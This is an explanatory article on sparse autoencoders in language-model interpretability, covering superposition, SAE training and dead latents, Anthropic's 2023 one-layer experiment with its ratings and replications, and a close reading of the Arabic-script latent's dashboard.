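# Sparse autoencoders on language models: monosemantic features, feature splitting and feature dashboards

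## Background: mixed neurons, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection, called the dictionary. Many of these directions respond to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or strings of DNA letters. SAEs are a method in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by breaking it into parts that people can understand. Researchers examine the directions on pages called feature dashboards, which show when a direction is active and how it affects the model's predictions. A larger dictionary often replaces one broad direction with several narrower ones. This is called feature splitting, and it makes it hard to tell which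 directions, if any, the model itself uses.

### Tokens, layers and mixed neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For every token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Within a layer, the attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. The MLP layer consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the result through a simple function. This function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

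An activation vector is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) studied a one-layer transformer. Its residual stream holds 128 numbers and its MLP layer has 512 neurons, so an activation vector from the MLP layer has 512 entries.

Ideally, each neuron would stand for one thing, and a researcher could learn what it stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) opens with this ideal and notes that real models fall short of it. One neuron in Anthropic's small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask a server for a page) and Korean text. A neuron in Inception v1, an older image-recognition network, responds to cat faces and the fronts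 of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one is monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons are a poor basis for explaining a model. For example, a researcher who sees that the neuron in Anthropic's model is active can't tell from that alone whether the text is a citation or a line of Korean.

### More features than dimensions

The leading explanation of mixed neurons is superposition. It assumes that a model represents each feature, or property of the input, as a direction in activation space, meaning a pattern across many neurons. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, so a model that represents more features than that must let some directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that this overlap is worthwhile in language models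 because most features are rare. A model may have a feature for a person whose name appears far less than once in a million tokens, and giving that feature a whole neuron would be wasteful.

When one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too, an effect called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and methods, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three features share two dimensions. Their directions have length one and point 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The hidden vector is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The value read back for each feature is the dot product of the hidden vector with that feature's direction, passed through a ReLU.

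| True strengths | Hidden vector | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) | (−1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active at strength 2, interference gives each of the two inactive features a value of −1. The ReLU sets both to zero, so the readout is exact. When two features are active at strength 1, each lowers the other's readout by 0.5, so both are read out at half their true values. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

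The scheme therefore works only if features seldom occur together. If each of the three is independently active on one input in a hundred, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each were active half the time, the share would be 57% and the readout would be wrong more often than right. The ReLU matters as much as the rarity. Shi and colleagues also analyze two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A purely linear readout never recovers more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are, while a readout with a ReLU approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer.

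Overlaps can also be much smaller in a high-dimensional space than in a plane. Shi and colleagues review a classical bound, under which the squared overlaps among *d* unit-length directions in *m* dimensions add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*, counting each pair in both orders. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, this allows a typical overlap as small as about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the triangle.

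Elhage and colleagues showed that such arrangements can arise in training without being built in. They trained small networks to compress synthetic features into fewer hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them, varying how rarely the features were active. When the features were often active, a network kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, first in opposite pairs and then in other regular shapes, including the triangle above and a pentagon of five features in two dimensions. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

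The researchers chose the features in these toy networks, so they knew what to look for. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, and a mixed neuron on its own does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie at right angles to each other but are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. In either case, the units worth examining are directions, which need not line up with neurons.

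### Training the model to be sparse

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways of dealing with superposition: train models that do not have it, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. For the first approach, a penalty on hidden activity was enough to remove superposition in their toy networks, but it made performance somewhat worse.

Bricken and colleagues tried to apply this to language models and gave up. Even when they made activations so sparse that only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. The reason is that language models train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose that four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common, never occur together, and each lead to a different next token, and that the model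 has a single neuron that is either on or off.

If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of the cases. In the other three quarters it divides its probability among three tokens, for a loss of ln 3 each time. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, two candidates remain whether it is on or off, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. With no neuron at all, the loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39. An on/off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time, and a pure detector for something uncommon is nearly always off. A model with fewer neurons than features therefore reduces its loss by making its neurons ambiguous, even without superposition.

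Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture cannot produce fully monosemantic language models. Their evidence, a one-neuron example and a set of experiments with sparse activations, was limited for such a strong conclusion, and later work with sparse weights has weakened it somewhat. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the connection weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then cut each model down to the parts it needs for each of 20 simple tasks. These parts were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same training loss. The part that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

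*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary dense models.

However, Gao and colleagues estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of an ordinary model of equal ability, and expect them never to approach the efficiency of dense models. Some of their nodes also remained polysemantic, especially in the more complex tasks. For the language models people use, this leaves the second option, which is to look for the directions in a model that has already been trained.

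### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let **x** be an activation vector. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ **d**ᵢ

where **b** is a fixed offset, each **d**ᵢ is a direction of length one in activation space, and fᵢ is a number, zero or positive, that measures how strongly direction i is present. One unit of the autoencoder, with its activation value fᵢ and its direction **d**ᵢ, is a latent. The papers of 2023 and 2024 often call it a feature. This usage is convenient but it assumes an answer to the main question, which is whether the units that the autoencoder learned are the properties that the model represents.

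The network has two steps. The encoder computes the activation values from the activation vector:

**f** = ReLU(W(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

Each row of the matrix W belongs to one latent and acts as a detector. The encoder takes the dot product of this row with the centred activation vector, adds the latent's constant from **c**, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. This is the readout from the triangle example plus a constant that, when negative, keeps small amounts of interference from activating the latent. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its activation value, sums the results and adds back the offset to give the reconstruction, **x̂**.

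Training adjusts W, **c**, **b** and the directions to make the following loss as small as possible on average over a very large number of activation vectors:

L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term, the squared error, makes the reconstruction resemble the original. The second, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the latent activations. It pushes most of them to zero, so a few latents have to reconstruct each activation vector. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

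The penalty removes weak activations, as intended, but it also makes strong ones too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose that an activation vector, after the offset is subtracted, lies exactly along one direction with strength *t*, and that a single latent with activation f has to describe it. The loss is (*t* − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = *t* − λ/2. With λ = 0.5, a true strength of 2 becomes 1.75, and any strength below 0.25 becomes zero.

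The directions need a fixed length because of the same penalty. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that the network could otherwise lower its penalty by making the directions longer. If every direction doubled in length and every activation value halved, the reconstruction would stay the same and the penalty would fall by half, with no gain in sparsity.

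Using squared error also gave Bricken and colleagues some reason to hope that superposition would not reappear inside the dictionary. The argument against sparse language models depends on cross-entropy, which favours mixed neurons, but under squared error a pure unit can do as well as a mixed one.

The loss trains an autoencoder only to reconstruct activation vectors from a few latents. Whether those latents make sense to people or play any role in the language model's output has to be tested empirically. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of dictionary quality but did not find a satisfactory one. They relied on a mixture of reading examples, reconstruction error, statistics on how often latents fire, and tests on toy data where they knew the right answer.

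### Wide dictionaries and a simple encoder

The width of a dictionary is the number of its latents. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, a method that returns at most one direction per dimension, such as principal component analysis, cannot give each feature its own direction. Sparse autoencoders are therefore usually wider than the layer they describe. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on their 512 neurons and concentrated on one with 4,096. The researcher chooses the width in advance, so it does not measure how many features the model has. Wider dictionaries also take more compute to train. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a dictionary 100 times as wide as an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters.

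With a dictionary of 4,096 directions, infinitely many combinations can reproduce the same 512-dimensional activation vector. Only the sparsity requirement singles one out, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for finding the sparsest combination exactly. Sparse coding methods offer good approximations, but most search step by step for the best combination for each vector separately. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder instead computes the activation values with a single matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU.

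Bricken and colleagues tried several of the stronger algorithms but preferred the simple encoder, partly because it is fast enough for very large datasets. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors, and more data gave latents that seemed sharper to them. They also worried that the other algorithms might be "too strong" and find structure in the activation vector that the language model itself cannot extract. The triangle shows how this could happen. Any point in the plane lies between only one pair of the three directions, so a solver that assumes at most two active features can recover (1, 1, 0) exactly, while the simple readout returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the model's later layers can manage only the simple readout, the solver's values are correct for the vector but are not the ones the model uses. An encoder built much like an MLP layer should be less prone to this error. The reasoning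 is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that a later paper which repeats it leaves the empirical test open.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder can share weights or learn them separately. Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights, so that each latent detects along the same direction that it writes. This halves the memory and gives each latent a single direction. Bricken and colleagues kept the weights separate and found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder rows that pointed further apart, which helps prevent one latent from firing on the other's inputs. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who repeated the work on another one-layer model, found that a latent's encoder row and decoder direction typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 (1 would mean that they point the same way).

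### L0, dead latents and later designs

Nearly every paper on the subject also mentions L0 and dead latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 means that fewer latents describe each activation vector, usually less accurately at a given width, so a reconstruction error means little without the L0. Dead latents no longer fire on any input, so they take up width, contribute nothing and have little chance to learn. At four points in training, Bricken and colleagues identified the latents that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps and reset them using activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly.

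Later designs mostly change how the encoder decides which latents may be active:

- TopK keeps the *k* largest values for each token and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly and needs no L1 penalty.
- BatchTopK makes the same selection over a whole batch of tokens, which fixes the average but lets a complicated token use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged, and replaces the L1 penalty with a cost on the number of active latents.

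None of the three penalizes the size of an activation, which removes the cause of shrinkage. Dead latents needed a separate remedy, and Shi and colleagues report that without one, as many as 90% of the latents died in very wide TopK dictionaries. Improving the encoder's initialization and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the others fail to reconstruct reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. Most of these gains are in reconstruction and the use of the available width. In a blinded comparison, human raters found the latents of the Gated SAE, another design that counters shrinkage, about as interpretable as those of the original recipe, although its reconstructions were better.

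### Work before October 2023

The basic idea is older than language models. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding, which describes natural images as sums of a few elements from a learned set. The name "dictionary learning" comes from the research that followed. From the 2010s on, several groups applied the idea to word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed that the vector of a word with several senses is a superposition of the vectors for each sense. Elhage and colleagues cite this as the earliest mention of superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to transformers, using one dictionary for the residual stream of all layers of a model.

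*Toy Models of Superposition* gave this work a new purpose in September 2022 by suggesting that the mixed neurons of language models might be separated with the same method. Following this suggestion, Lee Sharkey and colleagues reported interim results later that year from a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer of a small transformer and made wider than that layer. Bricken and colleagues credit them with singling out this approach while Anthropic was still pursuing it as one of several.

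Cunningham and colleagues followed in September 2023 with sparse autoencoders for the residual streams of two openly available models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored the latents with automated interpretability, in which a language model reads texts on which a latent fires, writes a description, and then uses it to predict how strongly the latent fires on other texts. On average the latents scored higher than single entries of the activation vector, random directions and the directions from standard statistical methods. The advantage was clear in the early layers, shrank in later ones, and had almost disappeared by the last layer. One latent fired almost only on apostrophes, and when they removed it from the residual stream, the model's prediction of the letter "s" worsened most. Two other latents fired on other apostrophes, such as those in "we'll" and "don't".

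## The 2023 experiment on a one-layer transformer

A few latents with obvious meanings, such as the apostrophe latents of Cunningham and colleagues, show only that a sparse autoencoder can find such units. Bricken and colleagues also wanted to know whether the typical latent is easier to interpret than the typical neuron, and how much of a layer's computation the latents account for. They used a transformer with one attention block followed by an MLP layer of 512 neurons, which is about the simplest language model that has an MLP layer.

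Such a small model probably represents fewer features than a large one, so a dictionary small enough to train might cover most of them. Its size also made it practical to train for a very long time, on 100 billion tokens, which the researchers hoped would give cleaner representations. Another advantage is that its MLP layer comes last. A language model outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability. In a one-layer model, each latent adds to these scores in nearly fixed proportions, so doubling its activation roughly doubles its effect. A latent's logit weight for a token is roughly how much the latent, when active, raises or lowers that token's score. The researchers acknowledged that this simple structure makes features more likely to be directions, so it is less certain that the results carry over to deeper models.

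### The models and the dictionaries

The researchers trained two transformers, A and B, on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. They chose a public dataset over Anthropic's own so that others could repeat the work. The two transformers differ only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

To collect training data for the autoencoders, the researchers ran the transformers on 40 million passages and kept the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each, 10 billion in all. They shuffled the vectors so that each training step drew on many different passages. Training ran for one million steps of 8,192 vectors each, about 8.2 billion in total, and used no vector twice.

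Each dictionary latent has a three-part name. For example, A/1/3450 is latent 3450 in run 1 on transformer A. Runs A/0 to A/5 use the same L1 coefficient and increase in width, from 512 latents in A/0 to 4,096 in A/1, 16,384 in A/2 and 131,072 in A/5. Neurons have names such as A/neurons/32. Most of the results below come from A/1.

### Dead and very rare latents

Bricken and colleagues called their procedure for resetting dead latents resampling. It works as follows:

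1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Run the current autoencoder on 819,200 randomly chosen activation vectors and record its loss on each.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these vectors with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. A vector with three times the loss of another has nine times the chance.
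4. Scale the vector to length one and make it the latent's new direction.
5. Use the same vector as the latent's encoder row, but scale it to a fifth of the average length of the live latents' rows. Set the latent's constant to zero.
6. Clear the training algorithm's stored averages of past gradients for every weight that has changed.

A resampled latent therefore starts out pointing toward an input that the dictionary reconstructs badly. Its short encoder row makes it fire only weakly at first, which limits the disturbance to the other latents. Resampling worked better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them random weights, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge. All four resets fall within the first tenth of training. At the end, 168 of the 4,096 latents in A/1 were dead, meaning that they fired on none of 100 million tokens. Gao, Dupré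 la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, still list dead latents among the obstacles to studying how autoencoders behave as they grow.

Besides the dead latents, many others fired so rarely that they were effectively dead. The researchers therefore also computed each latent's density, the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero, and plotted histograms of the densities on a logarithmic scale. Many histograms had two peaks. In run A/16, for example, one peak lay near one token in 100,000 and the other near one in 10 million. The researchers informally judged almost all latents in the denser group to be interpretable, and almost none in the rarer group.

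Bricken and colleagues used the histograms as a quick check on each training run, counting the latents in the denser group and noting how rare the rarest of these were. In wide dictionaries with a strong L1 penalty, the two groups overlapped, and separating them required two more statistics, the latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder row with its decoder direction. Longer training eliminated more of the very rare latents. The researchers concluded that the very rare group is a by-product of autoencoder training and does not reflect anything in the transformer.

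A latent that rarely fires can still be meaningful. Wider dictionaries kept adding rarer latents to the denser group, which suggests that even the widest did not capture everything the one-layer model represents. But rare properties are hard to learn because there are few examples of them. In 8 billion activation vectors, a property that occurs on one token in 100,000 appears about 80,000 times, and one that occurs on one token in 10 million appears about 800 times.

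In A/1, 292 latents were in the very rare group, each firing on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers excluded these and the 168 dead latents from all further analysis, so their findings about typical latents apply to the remaining 3,636, or 89% of the dictionary.

### Rating latents by hand

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any available metric. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. For each unit he formed an interpretation from the texts on which it fired and the tokens whose scores it raised most. He then gave points on a fixed rubric:

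| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit between the activating tokens and the interpretation | 0–5 |
| Fit between the boosted tokens and the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Whether boosted tokens that do not fit have clearly smaller effects than those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, not 15, because the one-point item applies only when some boosted tokens do not fit, and the item above it then scores below 3.

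To rate units across their whole range of activations, the researchers divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals. They drew examples from individual intervals and scored each interval separately against the interpretation of the whole unit. They did this because their earlier work had relied too much on the strongest examples, which can make a neuron that responds to several things seem to respond to only one. For example, if a neuron reaches an activation of 10 on Korean text and 6 on academic citations, its top 20 examples may all be Korean, and a rater who saw only those would call it a Korean neuron. The citations would appear only in the lower seven intervals.

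Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score for latent intervals was 12, which means he had a confident, specific interpretation that agreed with both the activating texts and the boosted tokens. The median neuron scored 0, which means he could not form a hypothesis. The researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, but called this threshold very subjective.

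The rater's taste alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The absolute scores are less certain, because he was a member of the team and nobody else scored the same units, so we don't know how closely raters would agree.

Strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some latents may point slightly away from the intended direction. If a latent's detector were tilted 20 degrees from its intended feature towards an unrelated feature at right angles to it, the latent would respond with about 4.7 to the intended feature at strength 5 and about 1.7 to the unrelated one at the same strength. The error would then appear only among the weaker activations. These have less effect on the output, but a latent that looks monosemantic could still be responding to unrelated features in that range.

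Even a sample from the whole range is drawn from texts on which the latent fires, so it cannot show how often the latent fires on similar texts, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) calls sensitivity. A latent that fires on half of all legal documents and on nothing else could score 14.

### Automated tests

Rating thousands of latents by hand was too slow, so the researchers also used automated interpretability, in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote descriptions and used them to predict activations. Its predictions matched the true activations much better for latents than for neurons.

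That comparison drew many of its texts from the unit's own activation range. When the researchers instead weighted the texts by how often they occur in the data, many latents scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores fell relatively little, probably because latents fire so rarely. If a latent fires on one token in 100,000 and its description wrongly predicts activity on one token in 1,000, the description gives 100 false alarms for every correct detection. The weighted score penalizes such small errors heavily and also rewards descriptions of when a latent does not fire. The researchers preferred the unweighted version, but its higher scores are weak evidence of how well a description would pick out a latent's activations in ordinary text.

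In a second test, Claude received a unit's description and 100 tokens, and judged whether the unit should make each token more likely in the model's output. Half of the tokens were random, and half ranked roughly 10th to 60th among those the unit boosts most. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude's mean accuracy was 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, and the medians were 74% and 53%.

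This is stronger evidence that the latents matter to the model than a good description of their activations would be. The autoencoder learns only from activation vectors, without the weights that turn them into logits, so nothing in its training makes a latent's boosted tokens match the texts that activate it. However, the test was not completely independent, because Claude saw each unit's ten most boosted tokens when it wrote the description.

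The 74% also understates how well some latents are understood. Latent A/1/3949 fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and predicts the full stop that follows. Because no other token has a high logit weight, the tokens ranked 10th to 60th are little more than noise, and even a perfect description would score near 50%.

Activation scores can also be high without any learned structure. A copy of the transformer with shuffled weights had a higher median on Claude's activation test than the trained model, mainly because many of its latents each detect a single token. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) also reports broadly similar quality metrics for random and trained models.

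### How much of the layer the latents capture

A dictionary could consist of interpretable latents and still leave out most of what the layer does. To estimate how much A/1 captures, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the transformer predicted the next token. They compared the damage with that of setting the activations to zero:

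loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the transformer's normal loss, L₀ is its loss with the MLP activations set to zero, and L_SAE is its loss with the autoencoder's reconstruction in their place. For example, if L were 3.00 and L₀ were 4.00, an L_SAE of 3.21 would mean that the autoencoder had recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A/1 recovered 79%, and A/5, which has 32 times as many latents, recovered 94.5%.

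For this purpose, prediction loss is more informative than the squared error that the autoencoder minimizes. The MLP layer's 512 activations feed into a residual stream with only 128 dimensions, so at least 384 of the 512 dimensions cannot affect the output. Errors in those dimensions increase the squared error but not the prediction loss. Nanda notes the same mismatch in his replication and suggests training on the layer's output instead.

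The researchers nevertheless advised taking the percentages "with a significant grain of salt", for several reasons:

- They expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point should require more latents than the one before. A dictionary that recovers 79% of the loss may have found far less than 79% of the features.
- Loss recovered measures reconstruction, not understanding. Latents that nobody can interpret contribute to it as much as the others do.
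- Setting all activations to zero may be an especially harmful thing to do to a transformer, which makes any replacement look good by comparison.
- In informal experiments whose data they did not publish, a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similarly high percentages. Much of the layer's contribution may therefore be easy to reproduce.

The choice of baseline makes a modest difference in Nanda's replication. His autoencoder recovered 92% of the loss, but replacing the activations with their average, which carries no information about the text, already recovered 25%. Measured from that baseline, his autoencoder recovered about 89%. The correction would be larger for a dictionary that recovered less of the loss.

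Bricken and colleagues still thought the 79% reflected something real, because removing individual latents made the expected tokens less likely and artificially activating them produced the expected text. They also described a closer measure of understanding, which replaces each latent's activation with the value a language model predicts from the latent's description. They estimated that, at the prices of the time, the simplest way to do this for 100,000 latents would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens.

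### The same latents in a second model

To test whether latents were accidents of one training run, Bricken and colleagues compared A/1 with B/1, a dictionary they trained for a second transformer, B, on activation vectors from different tokens. For every latent in A/1, they looked for the latent in B/1 whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation of these best matches was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the same search on neurons.

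Latents are more reproducible than neurons, although the comparison slightly favours latents because each had 4,096 possible partners and each neuron had only 512. Some weak matches may occur because the dictionaries divide the same material into latents differently, and others because the transformers themselves differ.

Latents with similar activations often had much less similar logit weights. The "pone" latent has a counterpart in B/1 with an activation correlation of 0.98, yet the correlation between their logit weights is negative. Both latents strongly boost the full stop, but their weights for the many other tokens are small and unrelated, and these determine the correlation. The researchers therefore multiplied each latent's activation by its logit weight for the token that came next, which ignores effects on tokens that had no chance of appearing. On this measure, latents that fired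 together also tended to help predict the same tokens.

The two transformers have the same architecture and training data, and Bricken and colleagues called finding similar features in both the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. They also found latents for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), hexadecimal numbers and words in capitals that resemble neurons in their earlier one-layer models, which had a different activation function. These matches are individual examples, and the researchers did not count how many latents lack a counterpart. They took no position on whether a model is composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description, but saw the recurrence as a sign that the features exist beyond a single model.

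### Replications

Nanda repeated the experiment in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. He used gelu-1l, an open-source model that has one layer with 2,048 neurons and was trained on web text and Python code. His dictionary had 16,384 latents, again eight times the number of neurons, but he trained it on only 2 billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on a single graphics card.

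He judged six of the first eight ordinary latents to be interpretable. One fires on headlines and boosts tokens that begin with a capital letter, and another fires on phrases such as "and I" and boosts "'ll". The sample is too small to estimate a percentage, but he did not select the latents for their clarity. He also found that about 92% of the ordinary latents had directions spread over many neurons, so the dictionary was not just reproducing the model's individual neurons.

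Very rare latents were a larger problem in Nanda's dictionary than in A/1. They made up about 60% of his dictionary, compared with 7% of A/1, although he counted latents that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, while the threshold for A/1 was one in a million. Removing them reduced loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. Nearly all of them had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired at once. A second autoencoder with a different random seed found the same direction. When Nanda prevented the encoder from using it, the rare latents converged on a new one.

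A reader of Nanda's post suggested that these latents are dying. The L1 penalty pushes a latent that isn't useful to fire as rarely as possible, and the best encoder row for this is one that keeps the latent from firing on nearly all activation vectors. The same row would work for every such latent, which explains the shared direction and the lack of any pattern in the texts. A dying latent also changes more and more slowly, because its weights are updated only when it fires. This explanation fits Anthropic's observation that more of the very rare latents die with longer training, but it fits less well with Nanda's training record, in which very rare latents became more common late in training. Part of the difference may come from his setup, because he replaced Anthropic's resampling with random new weights and failed to keep the decoder directions at length one.

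Another programmer replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues at closer to the original scale, with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 4,096 latents, and called the results excellent. Both replications support the claim that the method works outside Anthropic, but neither included the blinded rating.

Cunningham and colleagues had already worked with deeper models, and their evidence includes unselected latents and a test on a specific task. In an early layer, the first five latents in their arbitrary ordering had automated scores between −0.11 and 0.57. The highest-scoring descriptions concerned the number 5 and words beginning with "w", while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored lowest. For the task, they used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a version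 with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", stored the latent activations, and copied some of them into a run on the original sentence. Copying a few latents brought the model's predictions as close to the "Vanessa" version as copying a larger number of principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. But sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, which limited how close the predictions could get.

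In its summary of the 2023 work, Anthropic was optimistic about larger models and described the next primary obstacle as "engineering rather than science". One researcher who tried to repeat the experiment became more doubtful. He had expected his latents to be highly interpretable and at first blamed his training setup when some were not. He later concluded that some latents could be hard to interpret even if the autoencoder had found exactly the features the model represents.

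His argument rests on the fixed logit weights of a one-layer model. Suppose a latent with activation *a* has logit weights *u* and *v* for two tokens, and everything else in the model stays the same. The ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is then proportional to exp(*a*(*u* − *v*)). As *a* grows, this ratio can only rise, only fall or stay constant. But some properties, such as the time of day, require a ratio that changes direction. In texts that describe the sun as "high" or "low", the ratio of "high" to "low" should rise until noon and fall afterwards, which no single latent can produce. The model would need at least two latents that fire together, and someone looking at only one would see only part of what they do. This is a theoretical limit, and he did not show how often it affects latents in trained models. It may also be less severe in deeper models, where the computation can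 be spread over several layers.

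## Reading a dashboard: the Arabic-script latent

Ratings and scores describe the typical latent. To find out how far a single interpretation holds, Bricken and colleagues studied a few latents in A/1 closely and tried to establish five claims about each:

1. When the latent fires, the text is usually of the expected kind (specificity).
2. When the text is of the expected kind, the latent usually fires (sensitivity).
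3. The latent changes the model's predictions in a way that fits this kind of text.
4. The latent does not correspond to any single neuron.
5. A similar latent appears in a dictionary for another model.

The researchers' first example is A/1/3450, a latent that fires on Arabic script, which is used to write Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. They picked their examples because a program can recognise these kinds of text from the characters alone, which makes the latents in this section unusually easy cases. Text about fantasy games, their contrasting example, would be much harder to recognise automatically.

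### Activating texts

A dashboard's main panel shows texts on which the latent fires. For A/1, these come from 100 million tokens of the transformer's training data, with only ten tokens from any one passage. The panel displays each token with the four tokens before and after it, and an orange background marks the tokens on which the latent is active. The panel groups the examples by activation strength, from the maximum down to just above zero.

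The strong examples for A/1/3450 are clearly Arabic script, but the latent seems to skip parts of words. The cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Computers store an Arabic letter as two bytes, and for many letters the tokenizer makes each byte a separate token. The letter ث, for example, becomes the byte d8 followed by the byte ab. A/1/3450 typically fires only on the second byte.

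A nine-token window is enough to recognise a script but may be too short for other latents. If a latent fires on "the" only in physics papers, the words that identify the text as physics may lie outside the window.

### Specificity and the activation histogram

The activation histogram shows how many tokens the latent fires on at each strength. On its own it says nothing about meaning. Bricken and colleagues therefore coloured the bars according to how likely each token was to be Arabic script, which required a score that a program could compute for millions of tokens. They call this score a proxy. For a string of text *s*, it is

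log( P(*s* | Arabic script) / P(*s*) )

The score is positive if the string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the dataset as a whole. By Bayes' rule, P(*s* | Arabic script) equals P(Arabic script | *s*) × P(*s*) / P(Arabic script). P(*s*) then cancels, and the score becomes

log( P(Arabic script | *s*) / P(Arabic script) )

The researchers set P(Arabic script | *s*) to 1 if every character in the string belongs to an Arabic Unicode block, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. For a token that is only part of a character, they sampled random occurrences and counted how often it belonged to Arabic script. With P(Arabic script) at 0.0013, a purely Arabic string scores about 6.6 and one with a single non-Arabic character scores about −16. Because earlier text may cause the feature to activate on a token, they scored several strings ending in that token and kept the highest score.

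Arabic script makes up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which A/1/3450 fires. The share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. Even among the weakest activations, Arabic script is about 190 times as common as in the whole dataset. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the proxy counts full stops and spaces as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence.

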